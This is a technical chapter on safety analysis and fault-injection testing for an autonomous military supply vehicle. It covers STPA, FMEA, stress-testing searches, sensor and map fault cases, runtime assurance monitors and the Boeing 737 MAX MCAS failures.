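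The analysts first agree on losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, such as a death or a failed delivery. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings, such as the vehicle being too close to a person to stop. "Brake failure" is not a hazard in this sense, because it names one part and one possible cause. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that the design must enforce. In this example, the vehicle must always keep enough distance to stop.

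The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The supply vehicle's operator sends a route and can order a stop. The driving software sends steering, speed and braking commands to the wheels. Measurements return to the software, which sends status reports to the operator. Each controller works from a process model, its current picture of whatever it controls. The operator's process model is mental, while the software's is a set of stored values such as the estimated position.

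The third step is to take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the command to stop:

- **The software does not give it.** The vehicle drives on while its position is wrong.
- **The software gives it when it should not.** The vehicle halts across the entrance to a hospital.
- **The timing or order is wrong.** The vehicle brakes after it has already left the road.
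- **The command lasts too long or ends too soon.** The vehicle releases its brakes before a child has finished crossing.

Finally, the analysts write scenarios that explain why each unsafe command might occur. Feedback may be missing or false, the process model may be out of date, or the decision rule may be bad. They also consider safe commands that the vehicle cannot carry out, such as braking on ice.

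*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) summarizes the lander accident as a chain of events. Vibration in the legs produced a touchdown signal, which changed the controller's process model to "on the ground", and the controller disabled the thrusters in mid-air.

### From a wrong position to a test case

The same kind of chain can lead from "drives on while its position is wrong" to something a test team can carry out.

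| Step | Supply vehicle |
|---|---|
| Loss | A bystander suffers death or injury |
| Hazard | The vehicle is off the roadway and close to people |
| Constraint | The vehicle must stay within 1 m of its planned path or stop |
| Unsafe control action | The software gives no stop command when the true sideways error exceeds 1 m |
| Process model | The computed error is still below 1 m |
| Cause | The formula for error growth comes from a smooth test track |
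| Test case | Remove satellite navigation on cobbles and compare computed with true position |

Suppose jamming has cut off satellite navigation, and shelling has destroyed the walls that the lidar would match to the map. The vehicle falls back on dead reckoning. Its developers measured 2 cm of sideways error per second on a smooth track and wrote that figure into the software. The vehicle stops when the computed error reaches 1 m, after 50 seconds and 250 m of travel.

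On cobbles, vibration makes the true error grow by 6 cm per second. The error passes the 1 m limit after about 17 seconds, and for the next 33 seconds the software computes that the vehicle is still within it. By the time the vehicle stops, it is 3 m from its planned path, even though the inertial unit, the lidar and the stopping rule have all worked as designed. In a narrow street, that puts it on the pavement. The lidar still detects people, but someone stepping out of a doorway may be closer than the 9 m or so that the vehicle needs to stop.

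To test this, a team could lay out 300 m of cobbles on a closed range, in an area without landmarks the lidar could use, and drive the loaded vehicle over them at 5 m/s. The team would disconnect the satellite antenna at the start and measure the vehicle's true position with separate survey equipment. The vehicle passes if it stops before its true position error reaches 1 m and its computed error never falls below the true error. The second condition catches a vehicle that stops in time by luck.

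The operator is also a controller and needs the same analysis. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a drone that abandons a landing when it has too little fuel for another attempt. Its software infers a strong crosswind at the runway from sideslip at altitude, and has no measurement from the ground. The operator has heard that the wind on the ground is acceptable and expects the drone to land, so does not order it to. Likewise, the supply vehicle's operator may see a marker in the middle of the road on the screen and have no reason to send a stop command. The cobbles trial should therefore include an operator, to test whether the screen shows any sign that the position has become doubtful.

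### STPA before a real flight

In July 2023, a US Air Force squadron flew a large drone, the XQ-58A, with neural networks giving the flight commands. The aircraft had passed its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews when the team applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). According to the Department of Defense, the analysis uncovered another 50 safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

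Bowers and Thomas describe how the team treated the networks as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the protections around them would be enough. One protection capped the size of each command, but it did not block dangerous combinations of commands, or a series of permitted commands that swung the aircraft back and forth more and more widely. Another disabled the networks if the aircraft went outside set limits of speed or altitude. The team could not easily change those limits, so it could test the cut-off only by taking the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot's display could also mislead, because "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the networks were in control.

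The cut-off problem is easy to fix if the designers learn about it early. If a mechanism stops the supply vehicle at the edge of its route, the tester should be able to move that edge into the middle of an empty field. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing STPA during design, when such changes are easier to make. The XQ-58A's design was already final, so the team had to handle some problems through procedures instead.

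There was no comparison group for the count of 50 issues, and nobody knows how many of them would have led to an accident. Still, it is striking that they remained after the official reviews. The analysis took three sessions of four, five and two days, including training, which is a small effort compared with losing an aircraft.

The Department of Defense warns that the quality of the results may vary widely with the analysts' skill and the participation of experts in the field. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. Systems that use machine learning may need further steps. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with an extended version that also covers how developers build the learned parts. The extended version gave a fuller list of hazards but was more complex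 and took longer. The extension's developers ran the comparison themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an outside trial would be.

### Two analyses of one braking system

Sulaman and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes automatically. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22, but only 13 were on both lists, for a total of 30 different hazards. An attacker posing as a measuring device and an operating system that runs too slowly appeared only on the FMEA list, while automatic braking when no braking is needed appeared only on the STPA list. A team using only one method would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards.

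The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples, multiplying their sizes, and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. The same calculation for hazards gives 21 × 22 ÷ 13, or about 36, so about six would be on neither list. This is probably too low, because a hazard that is obvious to one analyst tends to be obvious to the other. Neither list contained any human errors, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to how little the system involves its driver.

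The study covers one system, and a different person carried out each analysis, so some of the difference may be due to the analysts rather than the methods. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared groups of participants on three systems. Those using STPA were on average 12% more effective than those using FMEA, and 21% more effective than those using fault trees, which work down from one unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA and 28 minutes longer than fault trees. STPA has a modest advantage across the two studies, but their results are also a strong reason for teams to use a second method as well.

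### Searching for the edge of failure

Automated search in a simulator can find failures that analysts did not imagine. In boundary search, software looks for conditions where a small change abruptly alters the system's behaviour, turning success into failure. It runs a set of widely spaced scenarios, finds neighbouring ones with different results, and concentrates new runs between them.

Suppose the supply vehicle hits a pedestrian dummy that appears 8 m ahead but stops in time for one that appears 24 m ahead. Four more runs, each halving the interval between those distances, locate the boundary to within 1 m. Repeating this with increasing amounts of simulated mud on the lens produces a curve of safe distance against amount of mud. The team then checks a few points on the curve at the range with real mud.

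The halving method works only if the vehicle succeeds everywhere on one side of the boundary. Li and colleagues showed that passing a hard test does not guarantee passing an easier one, so there may be failures far from the boundary, in the region that looks safe. Testing some random points in that region is a sensible precaution.

A search can also be too harsh. Li and colleagues found that many methods create situations that no vehicle could handle, such as another car cutting in at the last moment, and then count the crash as a software failure. They call this false rejection. The supply vehicle needs about 9 m to stop, so a search that lets pedestrians appear 5 m ahead will immediately produce collisions that reveal no faults in the code. The result may still matter to whoever sets the speed limit, because it suggests that 5 m/s is too fast for a street lined with doorways.

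### Adaptive stress testing

Most failures a simulator can produce are too improbable to be worth fixing first. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Engineers developed it to find near-collisions in simulations of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

Let *s*ₜ be the state of the simulated world at step *t*, and *x*ₜ the disturbance at that step, such as a gust, a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of direction. Let *E* be the set of failures, for example every state in which the vehicle touches a person. The search tries to

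maximise *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the run ends in *E*

where *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability of that disturbance in that state. In words, among all the sequences of disturbances that make the vehicle fail, the search looks for the most probable one.

A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances and improves over thousands of runs. Its score for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances score lower. A run that ends without a failure gets a large penalty, but the penalty is smaller if the vehicle came close to failing, which guides the algorithm towards failures before it has found one.

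Suppose the supply vehicle reaches the pavement if its position estimate shifts sideways by 2 m. Suppose also that the estimate picks up a random error each second, normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.4 m. A single jump of 2 m is then a five-standard-deviation event. Five shifts of 0.4 m in the same direction have the same effect and are about 22,000 times more likely, so the search will report the slow drift. This is useful because a programmer who worries about position errors may well write a check that catches only sudden jumps.

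The accuracy of the results depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. A team that underestimates how often people run into the road will rank the failures in the wrong order. The search may also keep returning small variations of one failure until the team fixes it or excludes it.

Attacks are harder to assign probabilities to than natural hazards, because an enemy does not jam signals at random. Once an opponent learns that a particular false signal sends the vehicle off the road, the probability of that signal depends on how many transmitters the opponent has. It makes more sense to search for the most harmful sequence of attacks the opponent could carry out, given limits such as transmitter power, and to use probabilities only for mud, weather and pedestrians.

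Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Software-Defined Defence* that OpenSBT, a free tool that searches for dangerous situations in automated driving, could also test a drone's navigation software. Their institute, fortiss in Munich, maintains the tool, and its developers worked with the car-parts maker DENSO to validate it on automatic emergency braking in two simulators. For drones, the search would target jamming or spoofing instead of the distance to a collision. The tool would still need a measure of harm, such as how far the drone strays outside its permitted area, because successful jamming does no damage if the drone copes with it.

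Sofia and colleagues are promoting their own institute's tool, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it against jamming, spoofing or blocked sensors. They recommend a small trial in 2026 or 2027 that changes only the goal of the search. This would be cheap and worth doing. Building a suitable simulator is likely to be harder, since a model built for testing brakes does not have to represent a satellite receiver under attack.

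### Broken inputs and hostile testers

Failure-path testing checks how software behaves after something goes wrong. Testers deliberately trigger a sequence of events that could lead to an error. The Department of Defense gives examples such as invalid inputs, lost network connections, crashes, full memory and two processes competing for the same data. One common technique is fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs.

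For the supply vehicle, a tester might load a map with a missing square, send a position with an impossible latitude, or restart the perception software in the middle of a junction. The vehicle should report and record the error, move to a fallback and recover if it can. A team that automates these tests can repeat them all after every change to the code. The tests are good at exposing careless error handling but tend to miss delayed failures, such as a memory leak that stops the vehicle after six hours. They also reveal little about false data that look valid, such as a map that is missing a bridge but loads without an error.

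In adversarial testing, people or software play the enemy. They look for weaknesses in the system, try to exploit them, and assess the consequences for the mission. The Department of Defense advises teams to repeat this with different kinds of attack as they learn more about the system. The method's main limitation is that the testers' idea of the enemy may be wrong. Recruiting some testers from outside the programme probably helps, since people who helped to design a defence tend to try the attacks they designed it to stop.

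### Learning from incidents

Reports of accidents and near misses describe failures that have already happened, so analysts don't have to imagine them. A team identifies the conditions that mattered, asks whether its own system could fail in the same way, and recreates those conditions in a test. The pedestrian whom the Uber car's software kept reclassifying was wheeling a bicycle, which suggests testing the supply vehicle at night with people crossing the road with bicycles, handcarts and prams. The vehicle should keep predicting where each person is going even when its software reclassifies them.

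*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) describes an early design for automating the next stage, in which a language model would read the record of a failed simulation and propose variations on it. If a search drone lost its target when gusts and poor satellite reception coincided near trees, the follow-up tests might use stronger gusts or an earlier loss of reception. Agrawal and colleagues want developers to review every proposal, because a language model can give a confident but wrong explanation of a failure.

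Incident records are biased towards failures that somebody noticed and survived to report. If a robot burns on the road, its log is destroyed, and its unit may blame enemy fire when an old map had left it stranded in the open. Runs that ended safely by luck will not appear in the records. Testers have to fill those gaps with simulation and fault injection.

### From failure modes to ranked scenarios

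A team may have listed hundreds of failure modes, many of them duplicates in different words. After merging the duplicates, it has to turn each failure mode into a scenario that somebody can run. Agrawal and colleagues divide a scenario into the task, the surroundings, the other people and vehicles present, and the stresses on the system. For example, "dead-reckoning error" could become "deliver a full load along a cobbled street with people in the doorways and no satellite signal". The scenario becomes a test once it has a pass mark.

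The team then ranks the scenarios by likelihood and harm. FMEA has a traditional formula for this, the risk priority number:

*RPN* = *B* × *A* × *E*

Sulaman and colleagues use a version that scores severity (*B*), probability of occurrence (*A*) and difficulty of detecting the cause (*E*) from 1 to 5 each, so the product of the three lies between 1 and 125. STPA has no equivalent score, although analysts can rank its results by the losses they lead to.

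The formula can mislead badly. In the braking study, the attacker posing as a measuring device scored 5 for severity, 1 for probability and 3 for detection. The product, 15, was the lowest of all 21 entries, below a warning light that fails to come on. Sulaman and colleagues themselves describe the figure as misleading. One reason is that the scores are not proportional to what they measure. On their scale, a probability score of 1 stands for 0.01% and 5 for 50%, so a fivefold difference in score represents a 5,000-fold difference in probability.

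A simpler ranking for the supply vehicle, with invented scores from 1 to 5, has the same weakness:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Harm | Product | Does the vehicle detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud covers the camera in a busy street | 5 | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| Dead-reckoning error grows on cobbles | 3 | 5 | 15 | No |
| Map shows a destroyed bridge | 3 | 4 | 12 | Only if the lidar checks the road |
| Radio link drops for two seconds | 5 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
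| False satellite signal beside a market | 1 | 5 | 5 | No |

Multiplying the scores ranks a possible massacre equal to a brief loss of radio contact. Three rules would correct most of this. Any scenario that could kill someone is tested, whatever its product. Any attack the enemy is equipped to carry out gets a likelihood score of at least 3, even if nobody has seen it yet. Where products are equal, silent failures rank first, because neither the vehicle nor its operator will step in. These rules raise the false signal's product to 15 and place it at the top of the list with the cobbles, ahead of the mud.

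The team uses these rankings to set the order of testing, but must calculate the number of runs for each scenario separately. The rankings also go out of date, because a new jammer at the front, a near miss in another unit or a change to the planner can move a scenario from the bottom of the list to the top. Scenarios that the team decides not to test should stay on the list with the reason, because the authority that approves the vehicle will want to know what the team left out.

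## What happens when a sensor fails, and how is that tested?

When a sensor on the supply vehicle fails, the outcome depends mostly on whether the software detects the failure. A few lines of code can detect that a lidar has stopped sending data. It is harder to detect that a lidar is reporting every distance as half a metre too long, because the data still arrives on time and in the right format. If the software misses the error, the vehicle brakes half a metre too late.

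### Seven kinds of sensor fault

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) groups camera, lidar and radar faults by whether they are caused by hardware, surroundings, calibration, software, or a combination of these. The cause matters for repair, but a tester can start from the symptom because that is all the driving software receives. For example, the software receives the same frozen picture whether a chip overheated or a program crashed.

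| Fault | Example on the supply vehicle | Likely to be silent? | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | The lidar cable comes loose | No | Data stop arriving |
| Frozen image | The camera software repeats its last picture | Yes, without a specific check | The picture stays the same while the wheels turn |
| Bias | The lidar adds 0.5 m to every distance | Yes | Comparison with another sensor |
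| Noise | An ageing lidar detector adds false points | Less often | Readings scatter more than usual |
| Misalignment | A knock turns the camera by two degrees | Yes | Camera and lidar place objects differently |
| Delay | Pictures arrive 0.4 seconds late | Yes, if the timestamps are wrong too | Comparison with an independent clock |
| Dirt or glare | Mud covers part of the lens | Sometimes, if the patch is small | Part of the picture loses contrast |

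A camera that points two degrees off makes a pedestrian 20 m away appear about 0.7 m to one side, so someone in the road may appear to be on the pavement. Possenti and colleagues note that each misaligned sensor still appears healthy, and that slow drift is especially dangerous because the vehicle keeps working while its sensors' readings gradually diverge. Their fault-simulation software can delay camera images by 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. At 5 m/s, the supply vehicle travels 0.5 to 4 m in that time, so a parked car is that much closer than it appears.

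### How combining sensors helps

If mud hides a pedestrian from the camera, the lidar may still detect a person-sized object. The software can also compare the two sensors' readings to detect that something is wrong, though not which sensor is at fault. A third sensor can identify the faulty one if it fails for different reasons than the other two.

*MambaFusion* (2026) shows roughly how much one type of sensor can make up for another. Its object detector kept 85% of its average precision, a standard accuracy score, with every camera removed, and 67% with the lidar removed. The developers had randomly removed sensors during training to prepare it for such losses. They conclude that the system preserves "essential safety margins", but an average over many objects can't support that, because it doesn't show whether the detector is missing distant parked cars or a person 8 m ahead.

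Removing a sensor is also easier on the software than corrupting it, because the software has to work out how far to trust bad data. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, corrupted the camera, the lidar or both in a driving simulator. They compared three ways of combining the two, using a driving score that rewards finishing the route and penalises infractions:

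| How the software combines the sensors | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight to each | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Learned weights that ignore sensor quality (TransFuser) | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Weights based on estimated reliability | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Equal weighting scored slightly lower than a system with only the corrupted camera, which scored 18.4. The gap is within the variation between runs, but it still suggests that a good second sensor may not help if the software averages it with a bad one. The third method estimates how reliable each patch of the picture or lidar scan is, and gives less weight to the damaged patches. Tao and colleagues developed this method themselves and tested it only in simulation.

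Their method also barely responded to a shift in colour, which raised its estimate of camera uncertainty to only 1.1 times the normal level, compared with 37.5 times for total loss of the camera signal. The colour shift was fairly mild, and Tao and colleagues leave open whether it affects driving. A team that relied on such an estimate to trigger a fallback would need to find out whether it does.

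### When sensors fail together

Combining sensors works best when their failures are unrelated. Suppose the camera and the lidar each fail on one trip in 1,000, for separate reasons. Both then fail on one trip in a million. If they share a power connector that comes loose on one trip in 10,000, the vehicle loses both about 100 times as often. Engineers call the loss of several parts for one shared reason a common-cause failure.

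Fog also degrades the camera and lidar at the same time. It reduces contrast in the camera picture, and it scatters and absorbs the lidar's pulses. A second lidar would help little, because the same fog would affect it.

The failure of a shared power supply is obvious, but a fault in a shared clock may not be. If the clock labels both camera and lidar data as 0.4 seconds newer than they are, the data from the two sensors still match, but both place a wall 2 m too far away. A bent bracket that holds both sensors has a similar effect, because the sensors turn together and their data still match. Possenti and colleagues warn that software faults, calibration faults and combinations of faults can all defeat methods that assume sensors fail independently.

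Test teams should therefore inject shared causes of failure as well as individual faults. They can cut the common power supply, shift the common clock, turn the bracket that holds the sensors, and drive through artificial fog. They can find more candidates in the wiring diagram, where any component connected to two sensors that are supposed to back each other up deserves a test.

### Runtime assurance

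Some faults will get past every check on the sensors. Runtime assurance limits the harm they can do by putting a small, predictable program around the main driving software. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to intervene and bring the system to a safe condition. On the supply vehicle, it could have three parts:

1. **A monitor** runs ten times a second. It checks the age of the latest camera and lidar data, whether the two sensors agree about nearby objects, and how much clear road lies ahead.
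2. **A switching rule** takes control away from the main software under fixed conditions, such as camera data more than 0.3 seconds old or too little clear road to stop in.
3. **A backup controller** keeps to the last path that the monitor accepted and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs the brakes, the steering and a measurement of wheel speed, but no camera.

The rule has to trigger while the backup can still succeed. At 5 m/s, the brakes need 6.25 m to stop the vehicle. If the monitor and the brakes together take 0.2 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels another 1 m. With a margin of 0.5 m, the rule has to trigger at least 7.75 m from the obstacle. If the threshold were 6 m, the vehicle would hit the obstacle even if the rule always triggered as designed.

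The main advantage of runtime assurance is that engineers can test a simple monitor and backup thoroughly, even if the main software is a neural network that nobody can fully explain. The Department of Defense adds that it lets teams try riskier experiments, because the vehicle has a reliable way to recover. The cut-off that disabled the XQ-58A's neural networks outside set limits worked on the same principle.

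But a monitor that measures the clear road with the biased lidar will calculate the same wrong distance as the planner and leave the planner in control. The monitor needs at least one source of information that does not share the fault, such as a short-range ultrasonic sensor in the bumper. The rule for handing control back needs testing too. If the main software regains control as soon as the data look normal, a loose cable could make the vehicle lurch repeatedly between driving and braking.

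### The pass mark

The distance to the nearest person determines how quickly the vehicle must respond. If a vehicle moving at 5 m/s takes one second to detect a fault and apply the brakes, it covers 5 m in that time. Braking at 2 m/s² then takes 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 m, so the vehicle stops 11.25 m from where the fault began. The earlier figure of about 9 m was based on slightly weaker brakes but a delay of only a quarter of a second.

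To turn this into a pass mark, let *D* be the distance to the nearest person who could be in the vehicle's path, including someone who might step off the pavement. With speed *v*, braking *a* and margin *m*, the longest acceptable time from the start of the fault to the start of braking is

*t* = (*D* − *m* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v*

With a margin of 0.5 m, the results are:

| Distance to nearest person | Longest time to respond at 5 m/s | Highest safe speed if response takes 1 second |
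|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 1.05 s | 5.1 m/s |
| 10 m | 0.65 s | 4.5 m/s |
| 8 m | 0.25 s | 3.8 m/s |
| 6 m | None is short enough | 3.1 m/s |

At 6 m, even an instant response would fail, because braking and the margin alone need 6.75 m. The vehicle must already be moving more slowly when people are that close. A programme that cannot make its monitor faster can still pass by lowering the speed limit in narrow streets, provided the limit becomes part of the approved operating conditions.

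### Designing a fault-injection test

The team first chooses what to inject. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), which describes a simulator for an autonomous racing car, uses four basic faults that fit in one formula:

*y*(*t*) = *k* · *x*(*t* − *δ*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *x* is the sensor's true output, *y* is what the driving software receives, *k* is a multiplier, *δ* is a delay, *b* is a constant offset and *ε* is random noise. Setting *k* to 0 gives a sensor stuck at zero, setting *b* to 0.5 m gives the biased lidar, and setting *δ* to 0.4 seconds gives the late camera. Frozen pictures, mud and glare need separate programs.

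The team next chooses when to start the fault. A frozen camera may have no effect on an empty straight road, but the same fault just before a pedestrian steps out could be fatal. The team should start faults just before a pedestrian dummy moves into the road, during braking, and in the middle of a turn, when the old image shows the wrong street.

Faults that come and go are harder to handle than permanent ones, which give the monitor plenty of time, or very short ones, which may end before they do any harm. If the monitor needs three bad checks in a row before it switches, a fault that spoils two out of every three checks will never trigger it. Tests should therefore include intermittent faults that recur at different rates.

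For a camera that freezes when the nearest person is 10 m ahead, the score sheet could look like this:

| Measurement | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from fault to braking | No more than 0.65 seconds |
| Fallback chosen | Stop in lane, with no attempt to drive back to base |
| Distance travelled after the fault | No more than 9.5 m |
| False alarms in runs without a fault | No more than one needless stop in 20 trips |

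Without the last line, a team could pass the others with a monitor that stops for everything. The supply vehicle's trip lasts 800 seconds, so a monitor that runs ten times a second makes 8,000 checks. If one check in 10,000 wrongly reports a fault, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless stop is about 55% per trip. Each needless stop could draw fire or block the road.

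Requiring three bad checks in a row would remove nearly all of these stops, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the response, or 1 m of travel. It would not help much against low sun, which can cause hundreds of bad checks in a row. The team has to weigh both kinds of error when choosing the setting, then rerun all the tests with that setting fixed.

### From the simulator to the street

A crash during a fault-injection run may have happened without the fault, so Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared runs with and without it. They tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, using a search program that varied the faults to find those that made it drive unsafely. They then reproduced more than 60% of the failures on a real car. That is a good result for a simulator, but a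 sizeable share of the failures did not reappear.

Laboratory tests can show how the same fault affects different manoeuvres. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests of driving software running on a vehicle computer connected to a simulator. When the share of missing camera images rose from 1% to 10%, the success rate for following another vehicle fell only from 99.6% to 94.2%, while the rate for overtaking fell from 97% to 55%. At ten images a second, a 10% loss averages one missing image per second, which a monitor that looks for long gaps would not detect.

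The most informative recent experiment used a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) collected 72 ways of distorting camera pictures and lidar scans. They applied them first to recordings, then to recordings replayed on the car's own computers, and finally to live sensor data while the car drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h, slightly faster than the supply vehicle. They tested two driving systems, one that steered by camera alone and one that used lidar to find obstacles and plan around them.

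Errors on recordings were a poor predictor of failures on the road. For the camera system, the five distortions that caused the largest errors on recordings did not include any of the five with the highest failure rates on the road. Simulated raindrops disturbed steering predictions on the recordings more than three times as much as a glass-like blur did, yet the car completed its route with the raindrops at full strength and failed at three strengths of the blur.

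The lidar results show that a high detection rate can be misleading. One type of random noise left 94% of detections intact on average, but a run with it ended in a collision after 10% of the route. Across the road tests, nearby parked cars vanished and reappeared from one scan to the next. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that even a brief gap can cause a collision. Test reports for the supply vehicle should therefore give the longest time an obstacle went undetected as well as the detection rate.

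The camera system did worse with real dirt and weather than with some of the simulated versions. It failed all three runs with real raindrops on the windscreen, although it had passed with simulated raindrops on a shorter section of the same street. It completed only one of the 12 runs with real mud, raindrops, low sun or wet ground. After Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained it on artificially distorted pictures, it completed all 12. Crude simulated faults seem to be more useful for training than for predicting which real fault will cause a crash. The trial was small, with three runs per condition, and took place on the street where the system had learned to drive.

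The equipment for injecting faults can also spoil a test. One detailed simulation of snow took about 36 seconds on average to process a single lidar scan, so using it on a moving car would have tested the effect of the delay rather than of snow. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded any distortion that took longer than 33 milliseconds for a camera picture or 200 milliseconds for a lidar scan, so they had to use simpler weather models on the road.

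Their injection method suits military trials because it does not alter the sensors. A program intercepts the data before they reach the driving software and passes on a corrupted copy. A separate safety system can still use the original data to stop the vehicle if the trial goes wrong. The team must record which system stopped the vehicle, because a stop by the trial's safety system counts as a failure of the vehicle's own monitor. Software cannot show whether a wiper clears mud, however, so the last few runs need real mud.

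### The Boeing 737 MAX

A test can also inject a fault in the wrong place. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measured this angle, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees, and 157 people died.

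Boeing had tested what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the tail stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots felt the controls grow heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and had indications that the nose was dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the failures that could trigger MCAS, such as a false high reading from an angle sensor.

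That omission removed most of the confusion from the test. In the real flights, the same bad reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the pilots had not responded as Boeing and the FAA expected (Shepardson, 2019).

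On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same 20-degree difference, but its pilots eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Anyone who had tested only that crew would have concluded that pilots could manage the fault. The magazine Aerospace America reported that the board wanted new tests to consider how average pilots would respond to every alert such a failure might produce.

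For the supply vehicle, this means turning the camera on its mount instead of ordering the vehicle to stop and asking the operator to deal with it. The misaligned camera may produce a sensor warning, an uncertain position estimate and a report of a blocked road within a few seconds. The tester can then record how long a typical operator takes to find the cause, and whether the operator sends the vehicle onwards in the meantime.

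## What happens when the map or stored data are wrong?

A wrong map can cause a silent failure even if every sensor works. The vehicle can detect the error only if its sensors measure the thing the map gets wrong.

| Error | Example | Can the vehicle's sensors contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Out of date | The map shows a destroyed bridge | Yes, if the lidar checks for a road surface |
| Shifted | Every street is 2 m too far east | Only with a second position estimate accurate to better than 2 m |
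| Wrong coordinate system | The software reads old military coordinates as satellite coordinates | Usually, because the streets do not fit |
| Missing object | A new wall crosses the road | Yes, once the wall is in view |
| Mislabelled object | The map marks a footbridge as a road bridge | Sometimes, from its width |
| Wrong terrain height | A ridge is 5 m higher than the map shows | Yes, with a sensor that measures height above the ground |
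| Stale list of targets or protected sites | A clinic has moved into a former shop | Rarely |

Mixing coordinate systems can cause large errors. On Soviet-era military maps of Ukraine, a set of coordinates marks a point more than 100 m from where a satellite receiver would place it. Heights can also be wrong, because receivers calculate height above a smooth mathematical surface, while most maps give height above sea level, and the two can differ by tens of metres. A ground vehicle should detect an error of that size on the first street it enters, but a missile flying to a set of coordinates may have no landmarks to check them against.

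The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to deal with because improving the sensor will not fix it. A lidar can measure a building's outline to within a few centimetres, but the outline often stays the same when a barracks becomes a clinic.

### One map, three uses

The supply vehicle uses its map to find its position, plan a path and stay inside its boundaries. It finds its position by matching the walls in its lidar scan to the walls on the map and combining the result with satellite navigation. It then plans a path along the mapped road. The boundaries keep it out of places such as a minefield. Army engineers have surveyed the minefield's edge and sent the coordinates.

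Suppose the whole map is shifted sideways by a distance *e*, and the software takes a weighted average of the two position estimates, with weight *w* on satellite navigation and 1 − *w* on lidar matching. The satellite estimate is correct, but the lidar estimate is wrong by *e*, because it comes from the shifted map. The average is therefore wrong by (1 − *w*)*e*. The planned path is wrong by the full *e*. When the vehicle steers along that path, part of the error cancels, so

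distance from the correct path = *we*

error at the minefield boundary = (1 − *w*)*e*

For a map shifted by 2 m, this gives:

| Weight on satellite navigation | Distance from the correct path | Error at the minefield boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 2 m |
| 0.25 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 0.5 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 2 m | 0 m |

The two errors always add up to 2 m, so changing the weights to reduce the error on the road increases the error at the boundary. A vehicle that relies entirely on its lidar will drive down the middle of the street but may still cross the edge of the minefield. A team that measured only lane-keeping would pass the vehicle.

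The weights also change during a trip, so the same map error can shift the vehicle by different amounts. In a street with intact walls, the software might put a quarter of the weight on satellite navigation, which leaves the vehicle half a metre off its path. If it then enters a square where shelling has flattened the walls, it has only satellite navigation left and moves another 1.5 m sideways.

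### Shifting the supply vehicle's map by 2 m and 20 m

A 2 m shift is easy to miss because satellite position errors are about that large. Software could average the difference between the two position estimates over the whole trip. If satellite errors have a standard deviation of 3 m and change independently about once a minute, averaging over a 13-minute trip reduces the uncertainty to about 0.8 m, just enough to make a 2 m shift look suspicious by the time the vehicle arrives. Averaging over ten such trips would reduce it to under 0.3 m, so a unit that pools its vehicles' records could find a shift that no single vehicle can detect in time. The improvement would be smaller if signals bounce off the same buildings on every trip.

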